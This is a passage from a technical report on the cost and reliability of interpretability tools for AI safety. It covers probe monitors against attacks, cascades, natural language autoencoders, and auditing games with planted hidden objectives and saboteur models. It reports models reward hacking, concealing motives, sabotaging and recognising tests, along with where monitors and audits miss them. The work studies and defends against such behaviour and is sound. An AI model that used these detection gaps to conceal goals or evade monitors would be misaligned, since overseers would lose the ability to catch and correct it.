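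Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that an automated attacker had carried out successfully against Beam. Without a monitor, 8.27% of all attempts succeeded. With the probe running, 0.56% succeeded without being flagged by the end of the turn. The probe still missed at least one successful attack on 16 of the 88 harmful tasks, down from 77 tasks with a successful attack when there was no monitor. The attacker had no feedback from the probe, and attacks that people design to evade a monitor can often do better than attacks recorded without it.

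### Delay

In the comparison above, the text monitor, Kimi K3, received each chunk only once it was complete. In live use, the operator would have to hold the chunk back until the verdict arrived or accept that the verdict might come too late. A probe can score a command while the model is still writing it.

The probe still slows the system somewhat, even though it performs so few calculations. Alfano and colleagues served Beam on four GPUs and released each token only after the probe had scored it. With 64 users at once and the probe sharing one of the four GPUs, total output fell by 4.8%. The median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, an increase few users would notice.

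Giving the probe a fifth GPU reduced the loss of output to 0.6%, but output per GPU, counting the extra one, was then about 20% lower than without a monitor. That is about as much additional hardware as one would expect from Anthropic's older classifiers, though each copy of the model would need less if several could share the probe's GPU. A developer who compares only the number of multiplications will miss the extra hardware and the lost output.

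Fast scoring doesn't guarantee an early alarm either. At the 5% setting, the timing of the probe's first alarm in the 2,828 harmful sessions was as follows:

| First alarm | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first harmful chunk | 279 | 10% |
| During the first harmful chunk | 1,586 | 56% |
| In a later chunk | 795 | 28% |
| Never | 168 | 6% |

The probe eventually caught 94% of harmful sessions, but it had caught only 66% by the end of the first harmful chunk. A later alarm may still have left time to block what followed if that chunk was a request, but it came too late if the chunk was a command that deleted a database. Recall for whole sessions is therefore a poor basis for choosing a monitor that is supposed to prevent damage.

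### Detectors built on SAE latents

Neither study included an SAE-based detector in its main comparison. The best evidence on such detectors comes from the work on harmful intent and the 113 classification tasks described earlier, where ordinary probes usually did better, especially on unfamiliar prompts. Those results are mostly AUROC scores, so they don't show how many attacks a latent would miss at a false positive rate such as 0.5%.

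A single latent in a standard SAE needs no more compute than a linear probe, so compute is not the main objection to SAEs here. SAEs that keep only the K strongest latents need more compute, because the software must calculate every latent's strength before ranking them (unless the developer replaces the ranking with a fixed cut-off). With 65,536 latents and Beam's activations of 5,120 numbers, this takes about 336 million multiplications per token. That is nearly a thousand times as many as Alfano and colleagues' probe needs, but only about 1.5% of what Beam itself uses.

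A probe is preferable mainly because it usually catches more. An SAE is worth considering when a danger is so new that nobody has labelled examples of it yet. If the dictionary already has a suitable latent, the operator can set an alarm on it the same day and use the flagged exchanges to start collecting labels for a probe. A reviewer can also see which other latents were active on a flagged exchange, whereas a probe gives only a score. The operator should at least test the latent on differently worded examples of the danger before relying on it.

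### Passing suspicious cases to a more expensive tool

An operator can use a cheap monitor and an expensive one together. In a tiered system, also called a cascade, the cheap tool checks everything and the expensive tool checks only what the cheap one flags.

Suppose a million exchanges contain 100 harmful ones. The cheap tool has 90% recall and flags 1% of harmless traffic. It raises 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. The expensive tool has 95% recall and also flags 1% of harmless traffic. The table shows the results of using each tool alone and both in sequence.

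| | Harmful exchanges flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | Exchanges the expensive tool reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap tool alone | 90 | about 10,000 | 0 |
| Expensive tool alone | 95 | about 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Cheap tool, then expensive tool | about 86 | about 100 | about 10,100 |

In sequence, the two tools catch 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of the harmful exchanges and flag 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of the harmless ones. Nearly half of the exchanges flagged by both tools are harmful, and the expensive tool runs on only about 1% of the traffic. If the cheap tool costs a ten-thousandth as much per exchange as the expensive one, the whole system costs about 1% as much as running the expensive tool on everything.

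These figures assume that the expensive tool is as accurate on the exchanges the cheap tool flags as on traffic in general. That is unlikely for false alarms, because a harmless question that resembles an attack will often trigger both tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts but 14.1% of harmless prompts that resembled attacks. If Flash were the expensive tool and all of the cheap tool's false alarms came from prompts like these, about 1,400 false alarms would remain instead of 100, and only about 6% of the alarms would be real.

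The expensive tool never runs on the ten harmful exchanges that the cheap tool misses, so even a perfect second tool could not bring the total caught above 90. If the two tools' errors are independent, the expensive tool alone would have caught nine or ten of those ten. The operator accepts this loss in return for the savings. Measuring the expensive tool's accuracy on flagged exchanges will not reveal the loss. The operator can find it only by running the expensive tool on a sample of the exchanges that the cheap tool did not flag.

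A lower cut-off for the cheap tool recovers some of these misses. If it then catches 97 of the 100 harmful exchanges but flags 5% of the harmless ones, the two tools together catch about 92, up from 86. But the expensive tool has to check about 50,000 exchanges, and about 500 false alarms remain. The first stage of a cascade should usually have a lower cut-off than a probe used alone, because a false alarm at that stage only leads to one more check.

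Kramár and colleagues tested a variant with two cut-offs, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, for the probe's score $p$:

$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } p \le \tau_1 \\ \text{the language model's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1 < p < \tau_2 \\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } p \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

The language model reads only the uncertain cases in the middle, so the operator also saves the compute needed to confirm the most obvious attacks. The drawback is that a harmless user with a very high score gets no second check.

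One such cascade had a lower overall error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Another setting, which sent 8% of requests to Flash, did better than either the probe or Flash alone. Sending more requests to Flash eventually increased the error, presumably because its wrong answers started to replace correct ones from the probe. The uncertainty is large, and most settings have overlapping error bars. The evidence that a cascade saves money is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate than Flash.

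### Monitoring the model's own conduct

In the examples so far, the danger has come from users. Developers also want to know when a model misbehaves on its own initiative. One such behavior is reward hacking, which means earning the reward for a task without doing what the developer wanted. For example, an agent might copy the answer key or exploit a bug in the program that grades it.

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts across three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) and three common tests for agents. This included copying solutions from memory and reasoning about hidden tests, so the models weren't necessarily breaking into other systems in most attempts.

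The researchers compared average activations on simple, artificial code examples and found a direction that accompanies reward hacking. To check what the direction means, they looked for ordinary web text that activated it strongly. One example was about computers that manufacturers design to be fast only during speed tests, which suggests that the direction represents gaming a measure in general, not just a pattern in code.

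Goodfire says its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that language models miss when monitoring an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before acting. The company sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. A developer who wanted to replace a chain-of-thought monitor with a probe would also need to know how many cases only the chain-of-thought monitor catches. If each catches cases the other misses, that is a reason to run both.

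False alarms are a much smaller problem when misbehaviour is this common. Suppose 500 of 1,000 attempts involve reward hacking, and a probe has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It will raise 450 true alarms and five false ones. A second stage would add little here, but the same probe would be almost useless without one if only 100 in a million inputs were attacks.

OpenAI uses several layers to monitor its own internal traffic, where serious misbehaviour should be far less common. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) lists activation probes as the lowest layer, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. According to *Rogue AI agents and the call for white box monitoring*, the probes check every token the model produces and pass on whatever looks concerning. As in the worked example, the later layers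 could miss anything the probes miss, unless OpenAI also sends those layers cases from elsewhere.

Anthropic has been more cautious about relying on a model's internals. In the December 2026 update, Lindsey calls monitoring internals increasingly urgent, citing among other things OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but its interpretability team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

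This caution is about translation tools, which are very different from probes. For example, the natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed at Anthropic use a trained copy of the language model to describe an activation in words. Users don't have to specify the danger beforehand, but the training rewards descriptions that let a second copy reconstruct the activation, and doesn't directly reward truth. Writing a description for every token would also take far more compute than running a probe, so such a tool is better suited to a later stage, where it processes only a few suspicious exchanges.

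The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood. A developer who already has a working text monitor therefore has good reason to run a new internal monitor alongside it for a while and compare the two monitors' alarms on the same traffic before switching anything off.

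## Substituting a cheaper tool in a model audit

An auditor can't measure a cheaper tool's recall the way an operator measures a monitor's recall on labelled attacks, because the auditor is looking for problems nobody has described yet. When the tool finds nothing, the model may be sound or the tool may have missed something, and the auditor can't tell which from the audit alone. Running the reference tool on the same model helps only partly, because both tools may miss the same problem.

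It is hard to know whether an audit has missed something, and Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* lists this as one of the two main difficulties of auditing. To get around it, one group of researchers trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. The investigators' success rate is an estimate of recall for behaviours of that kind. Researchers can also measure what a tool adds by giving it to only some of the investigators.

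### Anthropic's 2025 auditing game

In 2025 Anthropic gave four human teams a model with a hidden objective. The model exploited flaws in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, and concealed this. Anthropic had trained it on made-up documents about 52 such flaws, such as giving recipes higher scores when they contain chocolate. To win, a team had to find the objective that connected the model's odd behaviors.

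Three of the four teams succeeded. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. Access beyond querying therefore seems to matter, but we can't tell from the game whether the weights or the data made the difference.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the interpretability tools that had earlier helped auditors win did so by leading them back to the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that automated auditors could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one trained on text that lacked the made-up documents. That failure illustrates the risk, described earlier, of reusing an SAE in an audit.

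Much cheaper methods also had some success. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) describes two ways of sampling from the model outside its usual role as an assistant. In the first, the model writes the user's next message, and in the second, it continues a third-person text about an assistant that keeps putting chocolate in recipes. In the original game, 1.2% of samples from the first method and 11.4% from the second revealed something about the reward-model flaws. At 11.4%, twenty independent samples would have a 91% chance of including at least one revealing answer.

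After Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues trained their Llama 3.3 70B copy of the model to resist interrogation, neither method worked on it, and both rates fell to almost zero. One latent in a general-purpose SAE was active both when the copy exploited a flaw and on the made-up documents. But in the original Llama, the same latent responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text, and the researchers aren't sure that finding it would have led an auditor to the motive.

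Human teams can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent won 13% of the time. Pooling the findings of many agents running in parallel raised the win rate to 42% without any new tools.

### AuditBench

Testing a tool on one model can't show whether it works in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 planted behaviours, including flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and the other half from documents describing it. The researchers also trained every model not to confess, using either SFT, a basic method, or KTO, a stronger one.

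An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, investigated each target 16 times with each tool. It finished each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user-message sampling or text completion, with the agent writing the inputs | 34.5–35.0% |
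| Prefilling, with a helper model writing many inputs | 51.6% |
| User-message sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Summaries of test conversations run by Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's answer, and text completion means giving the model raw text to continue. None of the three best tools reads activations. The benefit came from a second model that supplied a wide range of inputs, since the agent used the same techniques poorly when it had to write the inputs itself.

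SAEs helped little on any type of target, though they were useful for particular behaviours. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 of 16 with an SAE, and 15 of 16 with prefilling and a helper model, so the cheaper tool was the better choice even for this model.

How the researchers planted a behaviour mattered as much as the tool. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, text completion with a helper model found 86.6% of the behaviours. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse.

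The averages also don't show which problems would be easier or harder to find with a different tool. With chat alone, the agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and a habit of deferring to mistaken users in 17. With Petri's summaries, it found the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and the deference in 41. An auditor who saw only the overall rates, 35.5% for chat alone and 30.9% for Petri's summaries, might think the two tools were nearly interchangeable.

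Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues also warn of a "tool-to-agent gap", in which tools with informative output often fail to help the agent using them. They had scored tools by whether the output contained good clues, to save time during development. On a model that cheated at programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers, the SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming. The agent asked generic questions about puzzles and never tested for the cheating. A more capable investigator might have followed the clue, so auditors should measure a tool's value again whenever the investigator changes.

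### Saving on human readers

Audits also take a lot of people's time. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested how much Anthropic's own procedure depends on that time. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated tester produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

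The auditor got all five right. The automated reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The tester had correctly flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but it lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misconduct. The auditor found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. The developer could have skipped most of the human reading in this case, but not all of it. The saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did, so the result is weak evidence about models that conceal their aims.

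### How natural language autoencoders are trained

The most expensive tool in recent audits is the natural language autoencoder (NLA). One copy of the target model, the verbaliser, describes an activation in English, and a second copy, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activation from that description alone.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the pair in two stages. Both copies first learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation, which gives an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser when the reconstructor gets close to the original activation, while the reconstructor keeps learning from the new descriptions. The finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8.

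NLAs are trained to do well at reconstruction, but the developer wants informative descriptions. This gives us a rare chance to test whether a proxy metric tracks how useful a tool is in an audit.

### Whether better reconstruction made NLAs more useful

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed NLAs for three Claude models through training and gave each NLA five tests, in which a grader had to recover known information from its descriptions. Scores rose with explained variance for all three models, although some gains were small. On one test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from 83% to 86%. That NLA had the lowest explained variance of the three but did best on four of the five tests. The target models differ too much for a clean comparison, but this result is reason enough not to use explained variance to compare NLAs for different models.

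Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked at tests closer to an audit. They trained 12 NLAs on Qwen3-8B for 500 steps each. Every test score rose steeply in the first 100 steps. Reconstruction went on improving after that, but the test scores diverged:

| Change after step 100 | What the descriptions had to reveal |
|---|---|
| Mostly kept improving | A secret word the model was hiding; a concept the researchers had injected |
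| Stayed about the same | Whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer; a blogger's age |
| Got worse | The period in which a book was written; the method behind a mathematical answer |

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a verbaliser can leave out information that would help an auditor in favour of information that helps reconstruction more. In the extreme case, it could get a good reward by copying out the text that produced the activation.

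Reconstruction was therefore a good guide early in training but a poor one later. A developer who stopped at step 100 would save 80% of the reinforcement learning steps and do as well or better on four of these six tests. One of the two exceptions is the secret word test, which most resembles a search for something a model conceals. A developer should use tests that resemble the planned audit to choose when to stop.

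A description can also identify an activation without describing it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a closely related system whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations.

### NLAs in the auditing game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then returned to the model with the reward-model motive. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated it with different sets of tools. Both the NLA and the SAE had been trained only on general data.

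Anthropic reports that, without access to the target's training data, agents with the NLA found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Agents without the NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The SAE had latents for single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model. The NLA sometimes described a habit as a known reward-model bias.

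The NLA's advantage depended on what else the agent could use. When the agent could search only the first-stage training data, which included the made-up documents, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing. Text search needs no access to activations, so a developer who has the training data should try it before using an NLA. The layer also mattered, since NLAs that read a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the motive.

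*NLA verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B*, a small experiment with AuditBench's models, suggests that training a model to conceal its behaviour can defeat NLAs too. On single-turn tests, one version of the method scored 0.40 on models without this training, 0.31 on models with a weaker form of it, and zero on models with a stronger form. The experiment used only five runs per model, and the classifier was given the list of possible behaviours in advance.

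### What NLAs found in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic also used NLAs on problems that nobody had planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and before any obvious cue in the prompt, as if the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker. This led researchers to look for faulty training examples, and they found some in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not.

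In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA suggested that the model had relied on an answer it worked out beforehand. An independent method, which traces how SAE latents influence an output, supported this explanation.

The third finding affects how far anyone can trust the audit's other results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions included a statement that the model was being tested. By this measure, Opus 4.6 was test-aware on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions, although none of its responses in the second test expressed that awareness. The rate was below 1% in ordinary conversations on claude.ai. It generally changed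 as expected when the researchers made prompts more realistic or steered the model towards or away from awareness of being tested.

### Invented details and running cost

NLAs sometimes produce false claims. One description of a couplet about a rabbit quoted a line about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. An auditor can check claims about the text against the transcript, but can't check claims about what the model was thinking in the same way. Claims about the general theme were right more often than specific details, and true claims were more likely than false ones to recur at several tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore looked for themes that recurred across descriptions.

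More training doesn't seem to reduce false claims. In one study their rate stayed roughly flat, and in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that unsupported details increased as descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing got substantially more accurate claims by adding 50 steps in which a judge rewarded true statements and penalised false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

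The reinforcement learning for an NLA on Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. Running the NLA also takes a lot of compute, because it generates about 500 tokens for each activation. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would require generating about five million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider doing this for much longer transcripts impractical.

An auditor can save work by averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. Bazzani and Mossing found that this helped when the relevant information was present throughout the stretch, as when a model was inventing a record it had failed to look up, but hurt when the information was concentrated at one point, as with the secret word. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for can't know in advance which case applies.

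Activation oracles are models that answer an auditor's questions about an activation. They are related to NLAs but cheaper, since they don't need reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* reports the best results so far on three of four auditing tasks with planted behaviours or secrets. But the auditor has to think of the question, and nobody would have thought to ask whether Opus 4.6 mistook an English speaker for a Russian. The question can also prompt an invented answer.

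### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

All these success rates, like the neuron results described earlier, come from planted behaviours. These may be easier to find than natural ones because, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, training on a narrow task changes a small and readable part of a model.

The strongest evidence for that worry comes from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which collected odd behaviours that had arisen naturally in Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 27B. For example, Gemma misstated the range of a function because of its parameter names, and renaming the parameters almost eliminated the error. An agent had to predict whether such a change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. SAEs, NLAs and activation oracles had all helped in games with planted behaviours, but none of them made these predictions better than reading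 the transcript alone.

However, the agent already knew what the odd behaviour was and had to work out its cause, whereas an auditor has to discover that there is a behaviour at all. The descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. That would be a serious flaw if the descriptions were meant to explain the behaviour, but a much smaller one if an auditor used them as leads to investigate.

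Testing a tool on models with planted quirks can also make it look worse than it is. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 19 such models, some of which had lost general ability during training. One tool it tested was the logit lens, which takes little compute and reads a middle layer as if the model were about to choose its next word. The logit lens revealed the quirk more clearly in models that had kept more general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. A developer who tested it only on damaged models might reject it unfairly.

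Planted behaviours are useful because no other test comes with a known answer. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues add that exploiting a reward model is a known problem in real systems, and that methods from the 2025 game later informed Anthropic's audits of production models. NLAs also did well on both planted and natural behaviours, revealing the planted motive and the faulty training data behind a natural fault. Planted tests are therefore worth running, but with several training methods, because tools may rank differently from one method to another.

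### Suggesting a problem and ruling one out

Auditors can use a cheaper tool to find possible problems for other methods to confirm, or to support a claim that the model has no serious problem. Many false leads are acceptable in the first use because somebody checks them. If one lead in twenty is real and each takes an hour to check, finding a real problem takes about 20 hours, which is little time to spend before releasing a major model. SAEs, NLAs and the model's own neurons can all be good enough for finding leads.

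In the second job, nobody checks the result, because there is no lead to follow. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a probability $p$ that a model has a certain hidden tendency, and a tool would find it with probability $r$. If the tool never reports a tendency that isn't there, the probability that remains after it finds nothing is

$$P(\text{hidden} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p\,(1-r)}{p\,(1-r) + (1-p)}$$

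With a starting probability of 10%, the results are:

| Chance that the tool finds the tendency if it exists | Probability left after it finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 15%, about the best for NLAs without training data | 8.6% |
| 58%, the best tool in AuditBench | 4.5% |
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

The NLA was at least four times as successful as the alternatives in the same game, but finding nothing with it would hardly change the auditor's mind. Even the best available tool for finding leads can provide almost no evidence that there is nothing to find.

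Repeating an audit with the same tool helps less than its average success rate suggests, because another run tends to miss the same behaviours. If each run in AuditBench had an independent 35.5% chance of success, 16 runs would all miss a behaviour only about once in 1,100 attempts. But with chat alone, the agent found the scepticism about regulation in only one of 16 runs, so its misses were concentrated on certain behaviours. A different kind of tool is more likely to find what the first one missed, so an auditor may want to keep an expensive tool even if its average success rate is no better than the cheap one's.

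Sampling can make a tool miss even what is explicit in a model's written output. In a test that gave Opus 4.6 the chance to blackmail an engineer, the NLA flagged fewer responses as test-aware than a grader who read the text. The 50 sampled tokens rarely included the short passage expressing suspicion of a test, and the NLA found no sign of that suspicion even in the tokens next to it. An auditor relying on the NLA alone would have underestimated how often the model was test-aware.

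AuditBench can't show how well a tool recognizes a benign model, because all 56 of its models have something to find. The sabotage test did include benign models. Treutlein and colleagues report that the auditor was more than 97% confident in identifying each saboteur, but for the benign models would say only that the chance of sabotage was below 50%.

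## Setting a tolerance threshold and testing against it

A developer who wants to replace an expensive interpretability tool with a cheaper one has to decide how much worse the cheaper one can be. No public developer framework, safety case, standard or law appears to set a minimum accuracy, explained variance or loss recovered for interpretability tools used as safety evidence.

### What existing rules ask for

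Developers' frameworks describe the standard of proof in words rather than numbers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to have "sufficiently minimized" the relevant risks before it deploys a model with a high level of dangerous capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm is unlikely. The policy uses numbers for capabilities but sets none for interpretability. For example, one of its signs that AI has automated AI research is a doubling in the pace of progress.

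Anthropic came closest to setting a tolerance threshold in February 2026, when it published a goal for interpretability to provide "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". *Previous goals* (2026) records that the company retired this goal in October, after reporting that interpretability had become an important part of its alignment assessments. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) now has no interpretability goal. The roadmap calls the risk of catastrophic sabotage by today's models "very low (though not negligible)" and gives no probability.

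Safety cases could be a natural place for a threshold. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

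The laws build partly on the companies' frameworks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as examples. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also draws on ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. These rules concern how a developer assesses and manages serious risks, and none appears to specify how accurate an interpretability tool must be.

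Outside evaluators may eventually ask for more precision. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes six claims about monitors that independent evaluators could test from inside a company. One is that the monitors would detect an AI system running inside the company without permission. Someone would still have to decide how often the monitors must detect such a system for the claim to count as true.

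One commitment in Anthropic's policy usefully compares new tools with a named reference tool. The company promises classifier guards "at least as robust as" its first Constitutional Classifiers. The commitment still needs to specify which attacks count and how large a shortfall the comparison must be able to detect.

### A procedure for substitution

Without an outside standard, a developer can set a threshold in six steps:

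1. Name the decision the tool informs, and what happens after an alarm or a finding.
2. Estimate the cost of a miss and of a false alarm.
3. Write down the largest acceptable loss of recall, and the largest acceptable rise in false alarms, before seeing any results.
4. Run both tools on the same cases, including rare and out-of-distribution ones.
5. Read the cases where the tools disagree.
6. List the changes that will require a new test.

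The second step can use money when the harms are ordinary. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks, and a cheaper monitor would save $6,000 a day. The developer estimates that a missed attack costs $1,000 on average and a false alarm costs $2 of a reviewer's time. The daily gain from switching is

$$\text{gain} = S - A\,\Delta_r\,C_m - H\,\Delta_f\,C_f$$

where $S$ is the saving, $A$ the number of attacks, $\Delta_r$ the loss of recall, $C_m$ the cost of a miss, $H$ the number of harmless requests, $\Delta_f$ the rise in the false positive rate and $C_f$ the cost of a false alarm. If the cheaper monitor loses 2 points of recall and flags an extra 0.1% of harmless requests, the extra misses cost $2,000 and the extra false alarms about $2,000, which leaves a gain of $2,000. The developer would break even at a loss of 4 points. But if a miss really costs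 $3,000, the same switch loses $2,000 a day, so it's worth trying several estimates.

An average cost of $1,000 per miss could also come from 999 harmless misses and one that costs $1 million, so developers should first sort cases by severity and set a separate limit for each group. For harms that nobody can sensibly price, such as help with a nerve agent, they can decide how many false alarms they would accept to prevent one miss.

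### Why the threshold belongs on decision errors

A tolerance threshold is easier to judge when it is set in missed attacks, because a manager can decide whether two more a day is acceptable. Explained variance and loss recovered are quicker to compute, but nobody can say how much a point of explained variance matters.

The same SAE score can also correspond to different losses on the safety task. Using one SAE's reconstructions lowered a harmful-intent probe's AUROC by 0.0018 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. That SAE had a single published explained variance, so the developer couldn't have predicted both losses from any cut-off on it. Some scores are also too noisy to enforce a narrow limit, because a single run can't distinguish two SAEs unless they differ by several hundredths.

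Counting decision errors requires labelled cases, which are expensive, so the quick scores are still useful for screening. A developer with twenty candidate SAEs can discard the ones that reconstruct very badly, but should test the remaining few on decisions before relying on any of them.

### Fixing the accepted loss in advance

People who see the results before setting a threshold tend to find a reason to accept the observed loss. Anthropic partly avoided this problem in a similar substitution, though that one involved a way of attacking safeguards rather than an interpretability tool. In February 2026, it set out to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that would match or exceed the combined abilities of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses.

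The company then tested an automated system against three generations of its biological weapons classifiers, using the same eight questions as the bounty participants. Anthropic reported in October that the system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and matched it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months.

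This was a good design because the criterion was set before the test and both methods were tested on the same cases. But the criterion was loose. Anthropic had to judge whether the system's findings were "more substantial in aggregate", and a system can beat the best submission on every question while still missing some kinds of jailbreak that people found. An operator who wants to stop running the bounty would need to know about those missed jailbreaks.

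### The non-inferiority test

Medical researchers have a standard method for this sort of question, the non-inferiority test. If a new drug is cheaper or easier to take than the usual one, they only need to show that it isn't less effective by more than a stated amount, called the margin.

The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness*, distinguishes two margins. M1 is the whole effect the usual drug is assumed to have in the trial. M2 is the largest loss of that effect that doctors could accept. It can't exceed M1, because a drug with no effect might then pass.

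The same problem exists for monitors. If the reference tool catches 90% of attacks and a list of forbidden keywords catches 86%, the reference tool's advantage is 4 percentage points. With a 5-point margin, the keyword list would qualify as a replacement. A 2-point margin would require any replacement to keep at least half of that advantage.

Small losses can also add up over repeated substitutions. If each new tool may be 2 points worse than the one before, five replacements could lose 10 points even if every tool passes its test. The developer can prevent this by always comparing new tools with the original reference tool, as Anthropic has promised to do with its first classifiers.

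To run the test, take $n$ positive cases, meaning real attacks or real misbehaviour. Let $b$ be the number that only the reference tool caught and $c$ the number that only the cheaper tool caught. The measured loss of recall is $(b-c)/n$, and the largest loss that remains plausible is about

$$\text{upper limit} = \frac{b-c}{n} + \frac{1.645}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The 1.645 makes this a one-sided 5% test. A tool whose true loss equals the margin will pass only about one time in twenty. The cheaper tool passes if the upper limit is below the margin. Here are four possible results for 620 positive cases, 25 disagreements and a margin of 2 points:

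| Only the reference tool caught it | Only the cheaper tool caught it | Measured loss | Upper limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 12 | 0.2 points | 1.5 points | Pass |
| 14 | 11 | 0.5 points | 1.8 points | Pass |
| 15 | 10 | 0.8 points | 2.1 points | Fail |
| 18 | 7 | 1.8 points | 3.1 points | Fail |

The third tool fails even though its measured loss is only 0.8 points, because the data are still consistent with a loss of more than 2. It may still be good enough, and the developer can test it on a new, larger sample to find out. Adding cases to the original sample until the tool passes would invalidate the test, because even a bad tool will eventually pass if it is retested enough times.

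A common mistake is to declare two tools equivalent because a test found no significant difference between them. Suppose a developer tests both tools on 50 attacks. The reference tool catches 45 and the cheaper one catches 42, with five caught only by the reference tool and two only by the cheaper one. An ordinary significance test finds no significant difference, but the upper confidence limit on the loss in detection rate is nearly 15 percentage points, so the result is weak evidence that the tools are equivalent. This kind of test is also easier to pass with a smaller sample, because real differences are harder to detect.

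### How many cases the test needs

The number of cases depends mainly on the margin and on how often the tools disagree. If the tools are truly equal, the developer needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.84)^2 \times \psi}{\delta^2}$$

where $\psi$ is the share of positive cases on which the tools disagree and $\delta$ is the margin. The 0.84 gives the cheaper tool an 80% chance of passing. For a margin of 2 points and disagreement on 4% of the positive cases, this comes to

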